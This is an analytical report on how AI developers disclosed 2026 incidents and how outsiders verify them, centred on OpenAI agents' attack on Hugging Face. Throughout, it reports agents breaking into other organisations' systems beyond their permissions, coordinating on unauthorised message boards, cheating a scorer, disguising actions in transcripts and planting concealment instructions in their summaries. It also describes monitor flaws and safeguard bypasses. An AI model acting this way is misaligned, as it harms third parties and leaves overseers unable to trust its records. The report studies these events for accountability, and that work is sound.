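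The other rows have less detail. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* mentions Anthropic's July disclosure of three breaches during testing, and the Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) covers Meta's disclosure but gives no date for the breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened.

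The seven rows are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe, so many of the others may have been trivial. But each has its own five dates, and the delays between them can't be calculated from the total.

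### When the company notices late

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Its failure in this case was not noticing sooner.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes several missed chances. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing this again, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, a second alert led to evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

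The incident-response managers had not understood what the agents' messages to one another meant. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and access keys that OpenAI's agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some of them while dealing with the attack. OpenAI realised from this reply that its own agents were the attackers.

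A disclosure deadline would not have helped here, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. It needs better monitoring and a rule for when an odd event must be reported to someone with the power to stop a test. OpenAI says it is now writing such rules, with triggers based on severity and a clearer definition of who can pause or end a test.

Companies can also search their old records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, in a review that began after the Hugging Face attack. The breach had gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, nearly two-thirds of the time between the event and OpenAI's email. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent that email. Hugging Face had detected its intruders within days, but many victims will depend on the developer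 to tell them.

Such searches are expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search 50 petabytes of data. The review covers tests back to November 2025 and will take months. A company that does not search saves this money and has fewer incidents to disclose. As with Shavell's product tests, companies therefore need a duty to search for incidents as well as a duty to report them.

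### When the company knows and waits

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, at least 29 days later. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told the affected parties much sooner, even with partial information.

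OpenAI sent the email to a public address for security tips, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long". He was right about the first month, but the Australian government was partly responsible for those nine days. An agreed, staffed contact point in each government would shorten that part of the delay more than any new obligation on developers.

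The delay between OpenAI's email and publication is even harder to blame on one side. On 18 September the agency's head of security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Ministers' staff worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready.

In the wiki case, OpenAI knew about the incident and decided not to disclose it. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives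 had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

OpenAI's explanation was that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The article also notes that OpenAI had acknowledged other incidents, such as an intrusion into RubyGems, a public software repository, only after third parties had reported them.

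On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six more cases. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could put several cases in one report.

According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered one of the six cases on 9 August, one on 9 July and at least two on 25 May. It published them 38, 69 and 114 days later, respectively.

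Under the new framework, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams help decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. If the longer target had applied from the day of discovery, OpenAI would have published the August case by 25 August, three weeks earlier than it did.

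OpenAI's framework sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, and the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework's firmest commitments therefore cover the cases that matter least to outsiders. Kwon's promise in Sydney to notify affected parties immediately is more valuable because it covers incidents with victims. Both the framework and the promise remain voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

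### What the law counts as an incident

An outsider can compare these delays with the deadlines in three sets of rules. All of the deadlines are for notifying a government, and none requires the company to tell the victim or the public.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
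| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Closely follows California's list | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, since August 2025 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, from learning that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

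California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception by a model counts as a reportable incident only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception, and it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack fits the EU Code best. Agents copied private source code and took over part of another company's production systems, so it is hard to dispute that this was a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it to the AI Office. OpenAI had published the basic facts in a blog post by 21 July, but a blog post is not an official report. The company could argue that the EU's duties apply to models on the European market and that an internal prototype led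 the attack. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and was not an internal-only prototype.

It is less clear that California's law covered the attack. Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. But OpenAI's technical report describes models that sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator during a test of hacking rather than honesty. A regulator could reasonably call that deceiving the developer, though whether it showed a greater catastrophic risk would be open to dispute. If the law applied, the incident report was due by 4 August.

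The Medicare breach probably falls outside all three sets of rules. The Australian agency rated its impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. If the breach had counted as serious under the EU Code, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before it emailed Canberra, but the report would have gone to Brussels rather than Canberra. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome such a rule.

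Filling an abandoned wiki with messages injured nobody and destroyed little of value, so none of the definitions clearly covers that case either. OpenAI claimed that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company had signed one, the EU Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on reporting "critical safety incidents", the term California uses. The objection holds for serious breaches, but OpenAI's claim is reasonable for the wiki incident, although a company can disclose an incident without a standard.

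The break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models could be serious breaches under the EU Code, depending on what they did to the victims. Nobody can classify Google's May incident without knowing how much damage it did. Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused to, but the EU AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Each company's deadline would run from the day it learned that its models were involved. The table doesn't include those dates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the companies would have met their deadlines.

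The case closest to California's wording on deception harmed no one outside OpenAI. An unreleased OpenAI model added instructions to the summaries it used to continue its work, including one to conceal cheating. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. If a regulator judged that this raised the risk of catastrophe, a report was due by 24 August. OpenAI may have filed one, but the public can't check because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state will publish only anonymised annual summaries of the reports, starting in 2027.

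New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would change little for these incidents, because most of the 2026 cases fell outside the states' definitions of a reportable incident, since nobody died and the damage was limited. It would be more useful to require a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without authorisation, whatever the damage. Regulators would then receive many more reports, most of them about minor incidents, and would need staff to sort them.

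### Good reasons to wait

Investigations take time, and early accounts are often wrong. On 19 July OpenAI had an alert about odd activity on its own network and no sign that Hugging Face was involved. An accurate public statement about the alert that day would still have been misleading about the incident. But a company can disclose an incident before it finishes investigating and say what it does not yet know. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the intrusion ended and stated that the company was still checking whether the attackers had reached any customer's data.

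A company also has reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret from the public. If OpenAI had announced in August that anyone could get into the Medicare portal without a password, criminals might have got in before it was repaired. But the portal's owner has to know about the flaw to repair it. Security researchers commonly tell the owner of a flawed system at once, then wait up to 90 days before publishing. OpenAI did roughly this with JFrog, which made the internal system that OpenAI's agents had taken over. It told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the damage. The Medicare portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach, and OpenAI could have prevented 29 of those days by sending an email earlier.

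Privacy is a reason to leave out names. Victims may not want their customers to know that an AI agent got into their systems, and a detailed account can identify the victims. OpenAI's technical report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1" and still gives the dates and the consequences. The total of more than 100 notified organisations is given without names, and OpenAI could add the date of each event and each notice without identifying anybody.

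All three reasons justify sending a short first notice and adding details later, but none justifies making the victim wait a month.

### What outsiders learned from the reports

The Hugging Face disclosures were useful to people with no connection to either company. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's first announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) offered advice to organisations that run AI agents. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed it. Disclosures made months later would have come too late to help these organisations prepare that summer.

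OpenAI's 37-page technical report came 37 days after discovery. It added the warnings missed in May, June and early July, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated as the main news. Other developers can learn more from these missed warnings than from the attack itself. For instance, they can check whether their night staff know what to do when agents start messaging one another, and whether those staff are allowed to stop a test. OpenAI also concluded that this kind of behaviour does not clearly belong to either a safety team or a security team, so each company needs to decide in advance who is responsible.

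After the attack, OpenAI built a new test and reported that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This would reassure customers if it is right, but it is the company's own figure. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune noted, so it did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings.

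OpenAI's announcement may also have prompted its competitors to search their own records. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days later, and Meta disclosed its own in August. This timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration, similar to those at other companies, that had given the model internet access. Other developers would know from this to check their test settings, but they wouldn't know which settings to check.

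## Who can verify from outside, and what access they need

For most of the incidents of 2026, outsiders have little beyond the company's own account. OpenAI made an exception for the Hugging Face attack by letting three outside researchers read its agents' transcripts and publish a report. The researchers could not have written it with access only to the public version of ChatGPT, and even with OpenAI's help they could answer only some of the important questions.

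Outside checks range from a student questioning a chatbot at home to an employee reporting her own company. The table gives the usual terms for each type of check, though individual agreements vary widely.

| Who checks | What they can examine | Who usually pays | Right to publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics using the public product | Answers from released models | Universities and charities | Free to publish, but the company can close their accounts | Everything except the answers |
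| Researchers with special access | Unreleased versions, sometimes with safeguards off | Grants, often with free use of the model | Usually after the company has reviewed the text | Whatever the agreement leaves out |
| Paid evaluators | Whatever the contract covers | The developer | As the contract allows | Whatever the contract leaves out |
| Government institutes | Models before and after release | Taxpayers | The institute decides, within its agreement with the company | Anything, if the agreement is voluntary |
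| Auditors | Records, staff and systems, compared with a standard | The company, as in accounting | Often a conclusion without the evidence | Little in principle, but AI has no settled standard |
| Insiders who speak up | Whatever their jobs let them see | Their employer | Contracts and trade secret law restrict it, with some legal exceptions | Anything outside their own work |

Academics who use the public product are the freest to publish but have the least access, while insiders, who have the most access, can lose their jobs for talking about what they see.

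### What a model's answers can establish

Anyone with an account can question a model and record its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Such access can produce excellent evidence of a failure. For example, a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown that the company's safeguards don't always work.

It is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a share p of requests. The chance that n random requests produce no dangerous answer is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

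p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sends 10,000 requests and sees no failure can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a billion similar requests a day could still fail on almost 300,000 of them. Attackers also cause failures more often than random requests do, because they keep changing the wording until something works.

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A tester who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell that it has recognised the test.

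Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two kinds of access beyond querying a model. With white-box access, they can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, calculate which changes to a request are most likely to defeat its safeguards, and retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities. With what the paper calls outside-the-box access, they can read the company's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Only outside-the-box access would let an auditor check most promises about a company's conduct, such as a promise to finish safety tests before release.

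Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work through a restricted connection or on the company's premises, and be legally bound to confidentiality. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic began to give evaluators access on roughly those terms.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly disagrees, arguing that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any model design, and exposes fewer secrets. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, which is hard to accept for models that can recognise a test. Otherwise the two papers are compatible, since an auditor who reads all of a company's documents but never tries the model could miss a failure that any customer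 would quickly find.

### Testing without permission

Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A graduate student testing whether a model will help with poisons has to make such attempts, so the company could close her account during the study or, less likely, sue her.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

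One objection is that attackers would pretend to be researchers. A company could deal with much of this by letting universities vouch for their staff and judging suspicious cases on what the person did with the results. If the company picks its own testers instead, it can avoid its critics. Longpre and colleagues consider early access and free computing credits useful first steps, but want protections that depend less on a company's goodwill.

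Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where speakers wanted AI to have reporting systems like those for software flaws. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She also warned that AI is harder to examine than ordinary software, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and nobody may be able to trace the cause of a bad answer.

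In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept many more kinds of flaw, and a centre to pass each report to every affected developer. The centre would help because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others'.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Many had already promised not to take legal action against people who reported ordinary security flaws, and some now pay people who find ways around a model's safeguards. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would make ChatGPT Agent answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical dangers. But participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public may never hear about the flaws they reported to OpenAI.

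### Early access and government institutes

Some outside testers get access to models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of o3 and the final launch candidate to the American and British government institutes and to three private groups (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs). It reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so readers cannot assume that a card includes everything the testers found.

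The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both can draw on government specialists in weapons and hacking whom a university could not easily hire. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the agent and then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent itself, CAISI staff could take control of the session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites.

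In May 2024 the British institute reported that it had tested five models from major developers, which it did not name, and that all five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round their safeguards. Customers could learn that the problem was common, but not which models to avoid. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. A report that names the model is far more useful to anyone deciding whether to buy it, and exposes the developer to more embarrassment.

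The institutes get these models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to supply a model, supply it late or leave out internal records. A poor result doesn't oblige the developer to delay the release. A government depends less than a small non-profit on pleasing any one company, but it may want its country's AI industry to succeed.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, on seven questions about the attack. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh question, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the attack.

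Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe unusually good access. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six there because the company invited them back twice. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

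The return visits improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, using a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To test whether this set was complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Outsiders can seldom check the completeness of material a company has selected for them in this way.

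Several important things remained out of reach:

- The reviewers could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves.
- Their agreed period ended on 13 July, though agents went on to break further into OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date.
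- The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its planned repairs and the question of how training had produced such behaviour.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says in general terms that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues gave more detail, reporting that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. The agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and many had turned to cheating because their tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were impossible.

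The most worrying finding for other developers is that around 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised in the record. Every case the reviewers found was a small trial and was meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But companies rely on such records to monitor their agents, and a reviewer who assumed the records were accurate could miss a more skilful forgery. Wijk and colleagues looked for one and found none, but could not rule one out.

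The reviewers also could read only a small part of the material themselves. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers warned that the model might have lied to them and that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. A model from another developer could have partly checked the analysis, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its records.

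METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was important, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

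In a footnote to the report, the reviewers acknowledge that they knew a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Reviewers with a legal right to return would not have had to consider this.

Just before it began this investigation, METR set out what a thorough one needs. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR got most of the transcripts, some interviews and only the lesser of the two models, and its investigation did not cover the training data. This was enough to describe the attack well and to explain from the transcripts why agents joined it. They tended to help other agents, and they expected the message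 board's research on cheating to be widely useful. METR could not determine how this behaviour had arisen in training. The behaviour may not be limited to OpenAI, since Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Levels of assurance

"Independent assessment" can mean anything from two days with selected records to a permanent office inside the company. To make the difference clear, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

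Outside auditors would examine the whole organisation as well as its models. A model that passes every test might still be dangerous if its weights are easy to steal or if managers overruled the staff who ran the tests.

METR's review would probably come near the bottom of this scale, since it covered one incident in six days and relied on data that OpenAI supplied. The reviewers explained these limits at length, but a label would also warn people who never read the report. The higher levels have drawbacks, because auditors who stay permanently inside a company learn more of its secrets, and a small developer might struggle to pay them.

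The White House Accord sets no minimum level, so a signatory that hired an evaluator for a short, narrow test could claim to have complied.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

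Both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work there. OpenAI named its first four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

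| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess and report on risks | Six staff with offices, company computers and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve publication |
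| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Test models and whether they behave as intended | At an early stage | Anthropic pays, and Accenture is a business partner |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | A broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they can interview |
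| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", without a definition | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. The other evaluators at Anthropic have much less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest.

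OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

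Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation of a company is not independent if the company has the final say over it. It discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but readers can check most of the article's complaints against the terms the assessors have published.

The terms governing what an assessor can publish matter most when it finds something bad. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's researchers that staff ignored an alarm. According to an extract in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than silence, but the public would learn only that something was missing,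 not that it concerned an alarm.

A bigger gap is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. An internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and another could do similar damage without being on sale. If Transluce found that such a model regularly deceived its users, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. It may still publish a list of what it asked to see and whether OpenAI agreed.

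thezvi points out that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They deal chiefly with models, so they may reveal a good deal about risk and very little about integrity. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's claim that the projects support its promise, under the Accord, of independent assessments of its safety controls. That is plausible for the controls Apollo will test, but a signatory's compliance with the Accord as a whole would need a different kind of examination.

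Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so its findings could not come out before January. An earlier pilot gave evaluators similar access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers saw internal code and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

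OpenAI received a 61-page report from that pilot, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions. Keeping the weaknesses secret was sensible, but disclosing that a redaction exists would barely help an attacker.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to judge it leniently. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

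Anthropic's agreement with Accenture raises a similar concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture hardly depends on the fee, since its revenue is around $70 billion a year, but it has a product to sell with Anthropic, and a damaging report would make that product harder to sell.

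The non-profits METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI, but both need its permission to do their most important work. A developer can punish an evaluator whose findings are inconvenient by not inviting it back, and METR's reviewers admitted that the prospect of future access had been on their minds. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though a possible future buyer is still an unusual client for an assessor.

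Who chooses the evaluator may matter even more than who pays. A company that can pick whichever qualified group asks the fewest awkward questions doesn't need to influence the findings. OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends. It has a fair reason to screen them for security, and AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. All developers could instead pay into a shared fund run by a body that none of them controls. That body could choose the evaluators, and each company would have a right to object on stated security grounds.

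The companies have conceded the most on publication. METR can disclose and dispute redactions at Anthropic, and Transluce can report whether redactions affected its conclusions at OpenAI. In October, METR proposed that developers should also allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff. The companies have been slower to accept the interviews.

### Employees who speak up

Outside evaluators can request only the records they know about, but an employee may know of a test that went badly and that nobody mentioned to them.

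For years OpenAI made it financially risky for former employees to say such things. Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the terms soon after the report. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat.

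OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. By July 2025 it was the only one of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to have published its full whistleblowing policy. When a policy is public, employees can see whom they can approach and what protection they have, and outsiders can hold the company to it, although they can't tell from the policy whether managers follow it.

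California's SB 53 now gives some employees firmer protection. It covers staff at frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

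European protection covers more people, including contractors and former staff. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Employees who go to the press have protection only in limited cases, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. In both places, the law is more useful to someone who reports a breach or a grave danger to an official than to someone who is uneasy and wants an outside expert's opinion.

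A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 centred on talking to outside experts. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about a week before they published a letter to its oversight bodies on 8 October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

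Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

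OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and still wants to work with outside assessors.

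Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. Employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private, and a researcher can be sincere about safety and still break a reasonable rule. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about five weeks later, which is evidence against the strongest version of that fear, though all three researchers saw the narrow terms of the November pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise. The board's Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence and publish a short finding on whether the people OpenAI dismissed had broken a written rule, without disclosing the information involved.

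Even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, its remaining staff have good reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. California's law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so an employee who confides in one may have no protection under it. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

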